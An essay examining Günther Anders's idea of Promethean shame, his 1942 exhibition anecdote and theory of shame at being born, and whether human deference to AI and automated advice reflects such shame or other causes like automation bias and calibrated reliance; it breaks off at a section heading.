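# Promethean Shame and Human Deference to Machines

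## The idea of 1956 and the question it raises today

Promethean shame is the German philosopher Günther Anders's name for the shame people feel when they find themselves inferior to their own machines. He believed this feeling was new in history, and he published the idea in 1956, when few people had ever seen a computer. The term has come back into use because some writers see the same shame in how readily people now take advice, drafts and decisions from artificial intelligence (AI). They may be right, but there are competing explanations for why people follow machines.

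Anders was born Günther Stern in Breslau in 1902. His father, William Stern, was a psychologist now remembered mostly for the intelligence quotient. Anders studied with Martin Heidegger and with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a school of philosophy that begins from close description of experience. Husserl supervised his doctorate, according to Thesis Eleven's *Utopia Inverted* (2019). Anders was Jewish and an antifascist. He fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and three years later to the United States, where he spent fourteen years, according to Dawsey's *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026). There he worked odd jobs, including one in a factory, and kept a diary that supplied the first notes on Promethean shame. He settled in Vienna in 1950, became known as an opponent of nuclear weapons, and died in 1992.

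C. H. Beck in Munich published the first volume of Anders's main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), whose title means roughly "the antiquatedness of the human being". It contains essays on Promethean shame, radio and television, and the atomic bomb, and a shorter one on Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*. According to the historian Morat (2006), its basic thesis is that people can no longer keep pace with their own products or measure up to their perfection. Anders warned in the introduction that he would exaggerate on purpose, as a microscope does, to make visible what the naked eye would miss. A second volume followed in 1980; he planned a third but never published it. Christopher John Müller translated the essay on shame into English in *Prometheanism* (2016), and his translation of the whole first volume, Anders's *Obsolescence of the Human* (2025), came out in December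 2025, almost seventy years after the original.

### The shame and the gap

In a diary entry of March 1942, which opens the essay, Anders defined Promethean shame as "shame before the humiliatingly high quality of the things we have made ourselves". On his account, people feel this shame because they came into the world by the old, unplanned process of birth. They would rather have been made like a machine, which engineers calculate down to its last part.

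"Promethean" refers to Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods and gave it to humankind. Later centuries made him a symbol of human pride in making things. Anders used the name for the reverse, when makers feel small beside what they have made.

Anders also described a "Promethean gap" (*Gefälle*, also translated as "gradient"), the growing distance between what people can produce and what their other capacities can manage. In his account, imagination lags behind making, feeling behind doing, conscience behind knowledge, and the human body behind the devices it has to work with. He took his examples from the weapons of his time. People can build a hydrogen bomb without being able to picture what it would do, and can bomb hundreds of thousands of others without being able to mourn them.

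Promethean shame and the gap are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Shame is a feeling, so someone has to feel it, while the gap is a mismatch between capacities that can exist without anyone feeling it. In the case of the bomb, the trouble is that people feel too little. Some recent commentary comes close to treating the two as one. *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, an essay from Political Theology's symposium on the new translation, has the shame "fade" into the gap.

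A manager who dismisses four thousand people with one click and then goes to lunch is an example of the Promethean gap. A shop assistant who watches the till work out the change, and feels slow and clumsy beside it, may be an example of Promethean shame. The two ideas overlap at one point, since Anders called the body the most shamefaced of all the stragglers. But evidence that people fail to grasp what AI systems do, or what follows from using them, supports the gap without showing that people feel the shame.

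### Shame and the feelings near it

Shame here means painfully judging oneself, and not only one's act, to be defective, and wanting to hide. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech, and they often mistake four other feelings for shame.

Suppose the treasurer of an amateur choir makes a mistake adding up the takings from a concert and underpays the pianist by forty pounds. If she feels guilty, she thinks about how careless she was, and the feeling mostly fades once she has paid him the money and apologised. Shame would turn her attention to herself. She would think that she has always been hopeless with figures and that now everyone knows. Paying the pianist would not relieve that feeling, and she would rather miss Thursday's rehearsal.

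Embarrassment is milder and usually requires other people to be present. She reads out the wrong total, an alto corrects her, she goes red, people laugh, and it is over by the coffee break.

Humiliation is something another person does to the treasurer, as when the chairman holds up her sheet of sums in front of the choir and makes fun of it. She may suffer badly and still think that he is a boor and that she is a perfectly good treasurer. The main difference between humiliation and shame is that an ashamed person agrees with the verdict. Envy is directed at what somebody else has. The treasurer wishes she had her predecessor's head for figures, and perhaps resents him for it, without concluding that anything is wrong with her.

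If a spreadsheet finds the mistake instead of an alto, all five feelings are still possible, and none of them is strange. Anders had in mind an unusually deep kind of shame. The thought he described is something like "I am the kind of being that adds badly, because I was born and not built", which goes deeper than "I added that up badly" or "I am bad at adding".

Promethean shame also differs from embarrassment in needing no audience. Anders placed it between a person and a thing, and Political Theology considers it historically new because a person can feel it without another human being or a god looking on. It is harder to distinguish from envy, since someone who wishes to be a machine surely also wants what the machine has. Perhaps the best distinction is that the envious person wants the machine's speed, while the person Anders described wants to be the same kind of thing as the machine.

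The distinction between Promethean shame and humiliation matters because a rival account explains the present mood as humiliation. Sigmund Freud wrote in 1917 that science had dealt three blows to human self-love: Copernicus moved the earth from the centre, Darwin showed that people share ancestors with apes, and Freud himself showed that the conscious mind does not control mental life. The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski now adds AI as a fourth, arguing that machines will surpass people in intelligence, the quality people had thought made them special. Mint's *AI versus German philosophers* explains that Freud's word for these blows, *Kränkung*, means something between blow, affront and humiliation.

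One can take a blow and reject what it implies. Safranski does reject it: according to Watson's *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten*, he recommends more self-confidence in place of submission in advance, since machines lack feelings, a body and a will. A person in the grip of Promethean shame could not take that advice so easily, having already sided with the machine. (English adds a small trap of its own here. The "humiliatingly" in Anders's definition translates *beschämend*, which contains the German word for shame, so the definition does not make Promethean shame a form of humiliation.)

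### Words for following a machine

Researchers who study how people use automated advice have their own vocabulary, which has nothing to do with shame. Their most general term is deference, which means adopting a machine's judgement in place of one's own. A driver defers if she would have gone straight on but turns left to follow her navigation system. If she had meant to turn left anyway, her choice merely matches the system's advice. The term does not imply a fault, and the driver does well to defer if there is a traffic jam straight ahead.

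Automation bias is more specific and does name a fault, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses what the aid misses. For example, a writer types "form" where he means "from", the spelling checker underlines nothing, and he sends the letter without reading it through. He makes an error of commission if he follows the aid when it is wrong, such as by accepting its suggestion to change his client's surname from Thorne to Throne. In both cases he had the knowledge to catch the slip and did not apply it.

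Overreliance means following a machine in cases where one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. That comparison is easy to forget, but it matters. Suppose a weather app is right about rain on ninety mornings out of a hundred, while a woman who only looks at the sky is right on seventy. If she always follows the app, she makes ten mistakes; if she always trusts herself, thirty. Someone who saw her only on the ten mornings when the app was wrong would think she defers to it too much, but her policy is better than the only alternative in this example.

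To show that a woman relies too much on her weather app, we need to identify a kind of case in which she predicts the weather better than the app but follows it anyway. Mornings when black cloud already hangs over the roof might be one. Calibrated reliance means following the machine when it is more likely than the person to be right, and not otherwise. The woman's reliance is calibrated if she checks the app for the afternoon's weather and looks out of the window to judge the next ten minutes.

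People also err by following machines too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice although it is at least as accurate as the human alternative. For example, a weather app gets the forecast wrong for one picnic, and from then on the family asks an uncle whose forecasts are wrong more often. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when told that it comes from a machine than when told that it comes from a person. Suppose two friends guess how many sweets are in a jar, and both then hear the figure 420. The friend who believes it came from a computer moves their guess most of the way towards it, while the friend who believes it came from a stranger hardly changes theirs.

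Aversion and appreciation are measured somewhat differently, though the terms sound like opposites. Aversion is defined against a standard of accuracy, so anyone who shows it is making a mistake. Appreciation is measured by giving people the same advice labelled as coming from either a person or a computer. Those who favour the computer may have very good reasons, for example if the task is counting sweets and computers do it well.

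### From behaviour to feeling

None of these terms describes what the person feels. Several recent writers draw on Anders to describe it. Political Theology, in explaining Promethean shame and the gap, says that people faced with AI, or even with a spelling checker, go blank, "almost automatically deferring" to whatever they take to be faster and more accurate. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism*, from the same symposium, describes a modern human being who measures her worth against the flawless working of machines and falls short. Kravcenko, in *Promethean Shame*, interprets the whole AI boom as a sign that people are losing faith in being human.

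Anders's own text offers some support for this. He wrote that, for the companion he watched at a technical exhibition in 1942, machines had taken over the role that people in authority had played for earlier generations. If so, shame could plausibly lead to deference, because people who see themselves as lower in rank let those above them decide.

Shame could lead people to defer to machines, but that possibility is not evidence that it does. Anders made a claim about a feeling, while research on deference measures behaviour, such as whether people changed their answer, accepted a diagnosis, or left an error uncorrected. This behaviour supports his claim only if the feeling causes it. A driver who turns left because her navigation system told her to will probably explain that the system has traffic data, and that reason is sufficient without shame. People may also defer to save effort, out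 of habit, or to have something else to blame. If they would defer about as often without shame, the rate of deference is almost no evidence of whether they are ashamed.

Even if a researcher found that a painful feeling lies behind some of the deference, two things would remain to be shown. The feeling would have to be shame rather than, say, fear of a reprimand for overruling the software, and the shame would have to be about having been born, as Anders said. A junior doctor who follows a diagnostic program because she thinks she is a poor doctor is ashamed, and her shame may well drive what she does. But she is comparing herself with better doctors as much as with the program, and she need not be ashamed of having been born. Writers who conclude that Anders was right just because people defer to machines have not established any of this.

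A low rate of deference to machines would not refute Anders, just as a high rate would not confirm him. His companion at the exhibition lowered his eyes and hid his hands, though the machines on show gave him no advice to defer to. People who never follow a machine's recommendation could therefore still feel a good deal of Promethean shame.

The open question is whether people defer to machines out of shame or for other reasons. The evidence comes from case histories, experiments on following machine advice, experiments on how people judge themselves against machines, records of systems in everyday use, and surveys and interviews.

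## Anders's argument that people are ashamed of being born

On 11 March 1942, in California, Anders and a companion he calls T. joined a guided tour of a technical exhibition. Whenever one of the complicated machines started to run, T. lowered his eyes, stopped talking and kept his hands behind his back. Anders found this so odd that he watched T. instead of the machines. T. looked as if he were ashamed of having brought his hands, which were heavy, clumsy, obsolete tools, among such refined machines. Anders then decided that "as if" was too timid, and that T. really was ashamed. T. did not speak again until long after they had left, and Anders took the silence as support for his theory, since ashamed people try to hide.

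Anders opened the essay "On Promethean Shame" with this scene and then asked what T. was ashamed of. He traced the shame past T.'s clumsy hands to a more basic flaw, T.'s origin. Unlike the machines on show, T. had been born. People used to say that a man with the wrong parents was of "low birth." Anders thought that T. saw every birth as low simply because it is a birth, and that a man who is ashamed of how he came about must also be ashamed of himself as the result.

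T. said none of this, and Anders admits in a later entry that his companion never put his disappointment into words. T. may have looked at the floor during the guided tour because he was bored, overawed or unwell. Even if he was ashamed, he may have been ashamed only of his hands. The claim that he was ashamed of having been born is Anders's interpretation, and the rest of the essay has to make it plausible.

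### From pride to shame

Two days later Anders tried to explain how people came to feel this way. The self-made man of the nineteenth century could not bear to owe his existence to somebody else, and he was still proud of owing everything to himself. Anders argued that this pride collapsed because people succeeded too well, building machines so excellent that they began to feel wretched beside them. The Prometheus of today, whom Anders describes as a court dwarf among his own machines, asks "Who am I, anyway?" He too would like to be self-made, but his reason, like T.'s, is that he cannot bear that nobody made him.

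Anders knew that people had disliked the fact of birth before. In a note he mentions that stories about religious founders such as Moses tend to free them from the blemish of an ordinary birth, and that many people were indignant at the theory that humans descend from other creatures. He also mentions Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher active around 1800, who described a self that posits itself. Fichte's idea had a political point, because noblemen held their privileges by birth and a self-made citizen would owe them nothing.

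The Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Gunther Anders on Technology* (2019) adds René Descartes's argument that if he had made himself, he would have done it better. The wish to have been better made is therefore about three hundred years older than the exhibition. Anders could claim that the standard of comparison was new, because T. measured himself against the exhibits and not, like Descartes, against a perfect God.

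On 14 March Anders compared T.'s mistake with one that the Christian theologian Augustine described in his *Confessions*, where people worship some part of the created world and so give the thing made an honour they owe to its maker. T. also ranks the made above the maker, but the makers of the machines at the exhibition are human beings, whom Augustine counted among the things God made. T. therefore owes himself the honour he pays to the machines, and he degrades himself by withholding it. Anders added a legend from Molussia, a country he had invented. In it, the god Bamba made the mountains, felt ashamed before the peaks because he was not one of them, and has been invisible ever since.

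### Ashamed of not being a thing

When Anders read these entries aloud, he met the objection that T.'s shame was only a symptom of reification, which people were already sick of discussing. Reification means turning human beings, or what they do, into things. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács made the term famous, and according to Dawsey, Anders justified his idea of shame as an extension of Lukács's theory.

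T. was ashamed of not being a machine, which reverses the usual complaint about being treated like one. A woman in a call centre whose employer times her visits to the toilet, for example, may protest that she is not a machine. Anders considered calling T.'s feeling "thing-shame", but dropped the name because it would suggest that people are ashamed of being things.

Anders saw this shame as a new stage in the history of reification. People who have long been treated as things come to accept that things are superior, approve of being treated this way, and regard whatever in themselves is not yet thing-like as a defect. Eventually this judgment becomes second nature, and they feel it without having to reason their way to it.

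Anders called this change of sides desertion. The deserter joins the machines, measures himself by their standards, and despises himself as they would despise him if they could. Anders knew the pattern from the politics of the previous twenty-five years, when people under threat had often adopted the values and even the feelings of those who threatened them, believing that they did so freely.

Anders uses make-up as an example of people approving of becoming things. In the America he knew, a young woman would not go out with "naked" fingernails. Her nails were fit for the office, or even the kitchen, only when they had the same dead, polished finish as the appliances she touched with them. According to Anders, "naked" had come to mean untreated, so a woman on a beach could wear very little without shame if she had treated the parts of her body she showed.

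This example is not convincing. People painted their faces and nails thousands of years before factories existed, and a woman who feels undressed without lipstick is probably thinking of the people who will see her. Anders tries to answer part of this objection by distinguishing ornament, which heightens the beauty of a living body, from the new treatment, which tries to give the body the beauty of a manufactured article. But he offers no way to tell whether a given coat of nail varnish is ornament or the new treatment.

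Anders illustrated desertion with an American air force instructor who had told his cadets that the human being, judged by its tasks, was a "faulty construction". He took the story from a book by the journalist Robert Jungk, and did not care whether the instructor was joking. He argued that nobody constructed human beings, so only someone who already sees everything as a construction can find them badly constructed.

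Anders added a similar case in a note. In May 1956 an American crew dropped a hydrogen bomb about six kilometres from its target because the pilot failed to operate a lever. Thomas Power, the head of the air force's research command, explained that such things happen when one is dealing with human beings. Anders took this to mean that Power had come to see the pilot mainly as a source of error in otherwise perfect equipment, not just that everybody makes mistakes.

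Both remarks are good evidence of desertion, since both men judged a person by what the machine required, but neither is evidence of shame. The instructor's problem was practical, since aircraft could soon do more than pilots could survive, and he may have described it cheerfully. If so, a person can adopt the machine's standard without feeling bad about falling short of it.

### A body that stays the same

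The instructor's remark leads to the more important of the two human defects that Anders describes, which is that the body does not change. Anders thought the instructor would reverse the common view that machines are rigid and dead while human beings are alive and can adapt. He concluded that "things are free; the human being is unfree". Any single machine is rigid, but engineers rebuild and replace machines every day, so the world of products as a whole is always changing. A man who builds rockets, however, has practically the same body as a cave dweller.

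Anders's argument contradicted his own earlier view. In e-flux's *Unworldliness*, his early account of human existence starts from the idea that humans are "un-worlded", meaning that they have no world in which they are at home from the start. In a 1930 text he drew a hopeful conclusion from a similar thought, defining human beings as unfinished and free, becoming whatever they make of themselves. By 1956 he had decided that this definition looked plausible only because philosophers compared human beings with animals, which they assumed to be prisoners of their species. He wrote that people no longer live against a background of bees, crabs and chimpanzees but among light-bulb factories and radio sets, and that beside those they do not look free at all.

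Anders argued that the fixed human body limits what machines can do. Icarus fell in the Greek myth because the wax in his wings melted, but a modern Icarus falls because his body gives out while his wings still work. Anders therefore called the human being an unwilling saboteur of his own achievements. He compared him to a lame father who cannot accompany his talented children and is afraid of ruining their careers, so he sends servants in his place and waits at home for the report. The servants represent the recording instruments that engineers build into rockets.

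According to Anders, people do not accept this position. They dream of belonging completely to the machines, like the singers of a Molussian hymn who long to be, in the Hannah Arendt Center's translation, "As prosthesis to prosthesis in intimate conjoining". Since that is impossible, they imitate the machines. Anders called this *imitatio instrumentorum*, after the imitation of Christ. He called its practical form human engineering, the reshaping of the body to meet the requirements of machines.

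Anders was thinking of how the aviation of his time prepared people for extreme conditions. If a device will expose its operator to ice, the human engineer builds an installation that produces ice and puts himself in it. For thin air he builds a low-pressure chamber, and for violent turns a centrifuge. As Anders describes it, the engineer finds the point at which the body can only just bear the strain, practises there until the strain becomes a habit, then moves the point a little further out and begins again.

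In Anders's account, the human engineer tests the body to learn which of its limits can still be moved, whereas a physiologist might test it only to find where they lie. The engineer aims to produce someone who can perform a particular hand movement at a given height, speed and air pressure, within a given reaction time. The rest of the person is an unwanted by-product that nobody can remove, like the heat from a light bulb.

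Anders thought that this reversed supply and demand. Advertisers may talk people into wanting things, but even then people do the wanting. In human engineering the device has the requirements, and the human being has to come forward with a better offer. Whatever the device could do, if only it had a better operator, turns into the operator's duty. (American engineers also used the phrase "human engineering" for nearly the opposite kind of work, redesigning dials and levers to suit the people who had to use them. That work is awkward for Anders, because it shows that people who notice a mismatch between body and machine do not always blame the body.)

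Anders did not think the people involved would mind if someone called all this dehumanising. Asked what was to become of him as a human being, a man in such a programme would answer "his business" and point his thumb over his shoulder at nobody in particular, meaning that the question belonged to some other department, if one existed. Anders compared him to a patient who chooses not to know how ill he is because his health is the doctor's business. Anders wrote that when he worked as a labourer in California, the phrase he heard most often was "Forget about it", which people said to anyone who wanted to know more than his job required.

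This passage has more to do with deference than the exhibition scene does. The patient leaves a judgement about his own life to somebody else because he lives among specialists and has learned to stay out of their work. So the essay that introduced Promethean shame also contains another explanation of why people stop judging for themselves, one that does not require shame.

### Why he was not simply against change

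Anders denied that he considered the human body sacred. He called that position "metaphysical conservatism", meaning the belief that things ought to stay as they are because that is how they are, and said that no position was further from his own. He pointed out that nature itself changes species freely, and that even if every species had always stayed the same, nothing would follow about what people may do. He accepted that modern science had left morality without any support in the nature of things.

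Anders objected to the reason for the change. Human engineering alters people to suit machines and takes machines as the model. In doing so, people give up setting their own standard, and with it some of their freedom. This criticism doesn't apply to a woman who has knee surgery so that she can dance again, because the standard is hers. Anders would object if she had the same surgery to keep up with faster trolleys in a warehouse.

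Anders was unsure whether to call the human engineer arrogant or humble. Remaking the human being is surely presumptuous, more so than building the Tower of Babel, which was only an oversized building. Yet the human engineer also makes himself smaller. Anders concluded that he is both arrogant and humble, and called his attitude "hybrid humility" (*hybride Demut*), where "hybrid" suggests hubris as well as cross-breeding. He compared this to the religious prohibition of suicide. Religions accuse the suicide of reducing himself in a way that only a god is entitled to do, rather than of trying to become a god.

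It is often hard to tell whose standard a person has adopted. The pilot in the centrifuge may be adapting herself to an aeroplane, or she may be doing something unpleasant because she has wanted to fly since she was six. Aeroplanes exist because people wanted to fly. Anders would probably reply that such wishes no longer come first, and that people now want whatever the latest machine makes possible. That may be true of some people, but he does not show it, and without evidence for it, human engineering looks more like the hard training that musicians and divers have always put themselves through. The same problem affects the Hannah Arendt Center's reading, which treats Anders's essay as a dark forerunner of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who looks forward to people merging with their technology. Someone may wish to merge with a computer because he is ashamed of being flesh, or just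 because he wants to live longer.

### One of a kind

The second defect is that people perish. Products wear out too, but manufacturers usually decide how long they will last, whereas nobody calculated the human lifespan. Products can also survive in a way people can't, which Anders called industrial reincarnation. If a light bulb burns out, its owner screws in another of the same model, and for all practical purposes the old bulb is back. This remains possible until the manufacturer discontinues the model.

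Anders saw something of Plato's philosophy in this, since Plato held that particular things are copies of lasting ideas. His best illustration is the book burning of 1933. Anders wrote that the Nazis burned thousands of books without destroying a single page for good, unlike the fire at the library of Alexandria, because every page had hundreds or thousands of duplicates elsewhere. A human being has no duplicates, so a person who takes products as his standard will see his own uniqueness as a flaw.

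To prove that he meant real shame, Anders described visiting a dying man in a Californian hospital about ten years earlier. The man said that none of us amounted to much, and asked whether the doctors could preserve people like fruit. He added that they had no "spare men" either, though there were spares for everything else. His last words to Anders were "Isn't it a shame?"

In English, "Isn't it a shame?" means "Isn't it a pity?", and people can say it about rain at a wedding. Anders, who quoted the remark in English in his German text, treated it as a confession of shame. Without it, little in the conversation points to shame. The man was going to die, and he was sorry that nobody could prevent it. His talk of fruit and spare parts does suggest that manufactured goods had become his picture of permanence, where other people might have thought of the stars or God. But comparing himself with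 manufactured goods is not evidence that he thought less of himself for dying.

Employers can replace most people quite easily, but Anders argued that this does not cure the complaint, because each person is still unique from the inside. If a bus driver dies, another will drive the bus. The new driver will also say "I am I", but will be talking about somebody else. Humanists had always known this and had concluded that every person is precious. Anders thought he had found people who knew it and wished it were otherwise. He called their condition the malaise of uniqueness.

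Anders believed that people used pictures to ease their shame at being born. Everyone he met seemed to own photographs of themselves and their families, and the cinema, television and posters supplied billions more. He called this craze "iconomania" and explained it partly by the fact that pictures let people make spare copies of themselves. He thought the public adored film stars because they succeeded at this better than anyone. Like a brand of nail varnish, a star appears in thousands of copies, which can remain after she is gone. But Anders did not expect pictures to remove the shame completely, because a photograph cannot replace a person the way a new light bulb replaces an old one.

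Anders conceded that it would be an exaggeration to say everyone positively wants to exist in many copies. People may want to escape being unique without wanting to be a series, he wrote, just as they do not want to die but few clearly wish to live for millions of years. This concession is sensible, but it leaves his explanation of the craze for pictures weak. A grandmother who displays forty photographs of her grandchildren is more likely to be fond of them than to be ashamed that each exists only once. Anders himself called the wish for spare copies only one of the reasons for the craze, though one of the most important.

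### Shame as a disturbance of identity

By the end of the essay, Anders had to answer the charge that "shame" was only a metaphor, and he responded with a theory of shame in general. He argued that a person who feels shame turns towards himself and tries to recognise himself, but fails. He finds something that he both is and is not. He can neither accept nor deny it, so the attempt never ends and becomes a lasting state of confusion. Anders called this a disturbance of identity.

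Shame also has two objects, the flaw and an authority before whom the person is ashamed. Anders marked the second with the Latin word *coram*, "in the presence of". His teacher Husserl had mostly studied mental acts that turn towards their object, as when a man looks at a tree. In shame, a person turns away from the authority and wants not to be seen by it.

Anders's main example is a man with a hunched back. The man would like to say that he merely has the hump, as he might have a coat, but he has it as people have bodies, so he is "the one with the hump" whether he likes it or not. The authority in his case is a kind of tribunal on how human beings ought to look. He sits on this tribunal himself and agrees with its rules. A moralist may tell him that he has no reason to be ashamed of something he cannot help. According to Anders, the man has told himself this all his life without success,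 because being unable to help it is exactly what makes him ashamed.

Anders's argument rests on the claim that people want to be entirely free and entirely themselves, but eventually find that they did not choose everything they are. He called the unchosen things the "It", borrowing Freud's term *Es* (the "id" in English), but he used it much more widely, to include a person's body, sex, family and whatever else comes with being alive. He also called it the "ontic dowry", meaning what a person receives simply by existing and cannot give back. He thought that even someone who is ashamed of a bad deed is really ashamed of being the person who did it.

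The theory is the essay's best support for the step from T.'s shame at his hands to shame at his birth. Nobody chooses to be born, and every other part of the dowry comes with birth. If shame is always distress at what one is without having chosen it, then shame at being born is its most basic form, and T.'s hands were only the part of the dowry he happened to notice.

But the theory may be too broad. If all shame is ultimately about not having created oneself, then a hermit who is ashamed of his appetite is also ashamed of having been born, even without a machine. Machines would only give people something new to feel ashamed in front of, and Anders would have found a new occasion for a very old feeling rather than the new kind of shame he announced in his diary.

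Anders himself noticed that the theory did not fit one of the most common cases of shame, in which a stranger asks a small child its name and the child hides in its mother's skirt. The child is not claiming to be free. Until that moment it was simply part of the family, and now it has to be somebody in particular. Anders concluded that shame can run in two directions. The hunchbacked man is an "I" ashamed of being an "It", while the child is an "It" ashamed of having to be an "I". He suspected that the child's shame was the more original, because speakers in front of a crowd, foreigners and people in unusual clothes all seem to suffer from standing out.

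### The worker who falls out of step

Machines could in principle make people ashamed of being too much like a machine or of not being enough like one. A worker might be horrified to find that he has become part of a machine, like the factory hand in Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, who keeps making the movements of the assembly line after he has left it. Anders thought this figure was already out of date. In his view, the modern worker wants to be a good cog and is disturbed to find that he has not fully become one.

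Before turning to the factory, Anders looked for support in the dance hall. He heard jazz as machine music and supposed that the dancers were trying to become one with the machine for an evening. He argued that they would not need this ritual if they managed to do so at work. The argument assumes that the dancers were thinking of machines, and Anders himself counted it only as a hint.

The factory is a better case, and Anders knew it from experience. A new worker on an assembly line has to concentrate as hard as he can to work without thinking. A violinist also practises until difficult movements become natural, but she makes the violin part of her body, while the worker has to make himself part of the machine. Once he has succeeded, according to Anders, he is hardly present as a person. He loses his sense of time, and the end of the shift surprises him, as if he were waking from a dreamless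 sleep.

Then he gets an itch or a headache, or starts to think about something else. His hand misses the part, and the belt moves on. He notices himself only now, as a failure. Blaming his clumsy hand would not help him, because he has adopted the line's standard, which does not distinguish him from his hand. He was a working part of the machine a minute ago, and he can neither recognise himself in this useless leftover nor deny that it is him. Anders had found the same contradiction in the man with the hunched back, so he saw no reason to call the feeling anything but shame. He believed that it broke out thousands of times a day.

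Anders then admitted that T. was a poor example, because a man who only looks at machines is making an academic comparison, and one could dismiss his discomfort as an emotional luxury. Shame really breaks out when people operate machines and fail.

That makes the theory more believable, but it also allows more rival explanations. On a real assembly line there are other workers, who now have to deal with the missed part, and a foreman who may have seen it. Embarrassment or fear of losing his job would explain the worker's hot face just as well. Somebody also decided how fast the belt should run. Dawsey complains that Anders blames mechanisation where a Marxist would blame capitalism. The complaint seems fair in this case, because a worker who considered who had set the speed might well be angry rather than ashamed. The missed part also has nothing to do with the worker's birth, unless one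 accepts the theory that everything he cannot help can be traced back to his having been born.

In Anders's factory example, the worker who keeps up with the belt feels no shame, because he is scarcely there to feel anything. He feels ashamed when he falls out of step. If the same holds for advice, a driver who follows her navigation system without a thought should feel no shame until she misses a turn on its route. Writers who see Promethean shame in everyday deference to machines tend to miss this implication.

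## What would count as evidence for a shame that hides

When Anders read his diary entries aloud, his listeners objected that people ought to be proud of the machines they have built, that nobody had ever observed this shame, and that it was only the old problem of reification again. Anders answered all three objections near the start of his essay. His answer to the second matters most because it affects what could count as evidence for or against his claim.

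### Pride in the machines

When people said that "we" should be proud of our machines, Anders asked who "we" were. A few researchers, inventors and experts might talk that way, but he reckoned that ninety-nine per cent of his contemporaries had not made the machines. Factory workers had helped, but the work was split into so many small steps that no finished product showed what any one of them had contributed. Everyone else came across machines as goods for sale, and he called the shopping street a permanent exhibition of what one does not have. He thought a real person seeing a working computer for the first time would shake his head, whisper "My God, what it can do!" and feel half spooked and half ashamed, rather than exclaim at what fine fellows we are.

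Anders was right that few people build machines, but people are often proud of things they had no hand in. Football supporters who watched the match at home say "we won". Michael Collins, who flew on the first mission to land on the moon, recalled that people in country after country told the crew "we did it", which is roughly what the clown says. Even if Anders were right that most people feel no pride in machines, it would not follow that they feel shame, since most passengers on a tram are neither proud of it nor ashamed in front of it.

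The reply also creates a problem for Anders's theory. He defined the shame as shame before things "we have made ourselves", and he compared T. to a god who felt small beside his own mountains. If almost nobody made the machines, almost everybody who feels small beside them has been outdone by other people's work, which is a much more ordinary experience. His shopping street example has a similar problem, because a man who feels ashamed in front of a window full of things he can't afford is probably ashamed of being poor.

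### Reification again

Anders had a better answer to the charge that he had only rediscovered reification, which was that T. was ashamed of not being a thing. This suggests that if a call-centre worker protests that she is not a machine, that counts against Promethean shame in her case, whereas it counts in favour if her colleague apologises for needing breaks when the software doesn't.

Unfortunately, Anders also allowed for people who feel that machines are superior without believing that they are. Such a person could honestly tell an interviewer that she doesn't think machines are better than people, and Anders could still say that she was ashamed.

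### A feeling that nobody has seen

Anders readily accepted that his critics had never observed Promethean shame. He wrote that one can rarely observe it directly and usually has to infer it from behaviour, unless the ashamed person notices it in himself. He gave two reasons. Promethean shame arises between a person and a thing, so there is usually no other person present to see him falter, as there is with familiar kinds of shame such as sexual shame. Shame also makes people want to disappear, so they never quite show it.

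According to Anders, an ashamed person tries to disappear and always fails. He notices that his shame is visible and becomes ashamed of that too, so the shame grows the longer it lasts. To end this, he hides the shame instead of the flaw. He acts indifferent or becomes brazen, like someone who tears off his shirt so that nobody will suspect him of modesty. Anders thought Americans had adopted the bikini because they were ashamed of still seeming puritanical. He also compared the ashamed person to a woman in a torn dress who carries herself so confidently that the tear seems not to exist. People who do this often deceive themselves as well as others.

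This is believable as a description of shame, since most people know somebody who jokes loudly about the thing that hurts them. But when Anders uses it to defend a theory, he can count very different reactions as signs of shame. T. fell silent at the exhibition, and Anders took this as shame. If T. had chatted happily about the machines, Anders could have called him brazen, and if T. had yawned, Anders could have called his indifference a disguise. Denying the shame would not have helped T. either, since Anders ends the essay by claiming that people who dispute it do so because admitting it would make them blush.

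The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the same complaint about Alfred Adler, the Viennese psychologist who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who risks his life to save it. He said Adler's theory could explain both by feelings of inferiority, because the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that people's behaviour cannot support a theory that would fit anything they did.

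Anders's defence goes wrong because silence, showing off and shrugging cannot all be evidence of shame. If one reaction is more common among ashamed people, another must be less common among them. Suppose that of a hundred ashamed visitors to an exhibition, sixty go quiet, twenty-five show off and fifteen shrug. Of a hundred visitors who feel no shame, twenty go quiet, thirty show off and fifty shrug. Silence is then evidence of shame, because it is three times as common among the ashamed. A shrug is evidence against shame, even if Anders is right that shame sometimes looks like indifference.

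There can be evidence for hidden feelings if somebody says in advance which behaviour would count for them and which against. Anders made a few claims that could be used this way. He allowed that people may notice the shame in themselves, so it is worth asking them. He also said that shame grows the longer it lasts, whereas surprise and awe usually wear off. If T. had gone back to the exhibition every day for a fortnight, Anders should have expected him to become more uncomfortable, or at least to try harder to hide his shame. A man who was merely overawed would have grown bored within a few visits.

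### Exaggeration on purpose

Anders could also defend his claim as a deliberate exaggeration, a method he announced in the introduction to his book. In his view, people's feelings had fallen so far behind their products that many new feelings had not yet taken a definite shape. Some never would, and an observer could only infer them from panic or other disturbed behaviour. He therefore extrapolated from the way he thought people were struggling to change, and described them as if the change were complete. He admitted he risked passing off caricatures as portraits, but thought the method was fair because the age itself was one of exaggeration, for example in human engineering.

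One of Anders's examples is an American bomber pilot who helped destroy towns and whole regions during the war without thinking much about it. Afterwards the pilot tried to take in what he had done, failed, and fled to a monastery. A year later the newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." This illustrates the Promethean gap rather than the shame, but it is better evidence than anything Anders had from T., because the pilot described his trouble himself.

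The method is legitimate if readers remember what it can show. Anders compared it to using a microscope, but a microscope's user knows how much it enlarges and can check this against a ruler. Readers of Anders can't tell whether he has enlarged a feeling ten times or ten thousand times, or described one that didn't exist. An exaggerated picture may show the direction in which people are changing, but not how many have changed. Anders forgot this himself when he claimed that the shame broke out thousands of times a day. If his claim is only about a direction, it implies that the shame should have become easier to find as machines improved since 1956, which one could check.

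### Whether shame needs an onlooker

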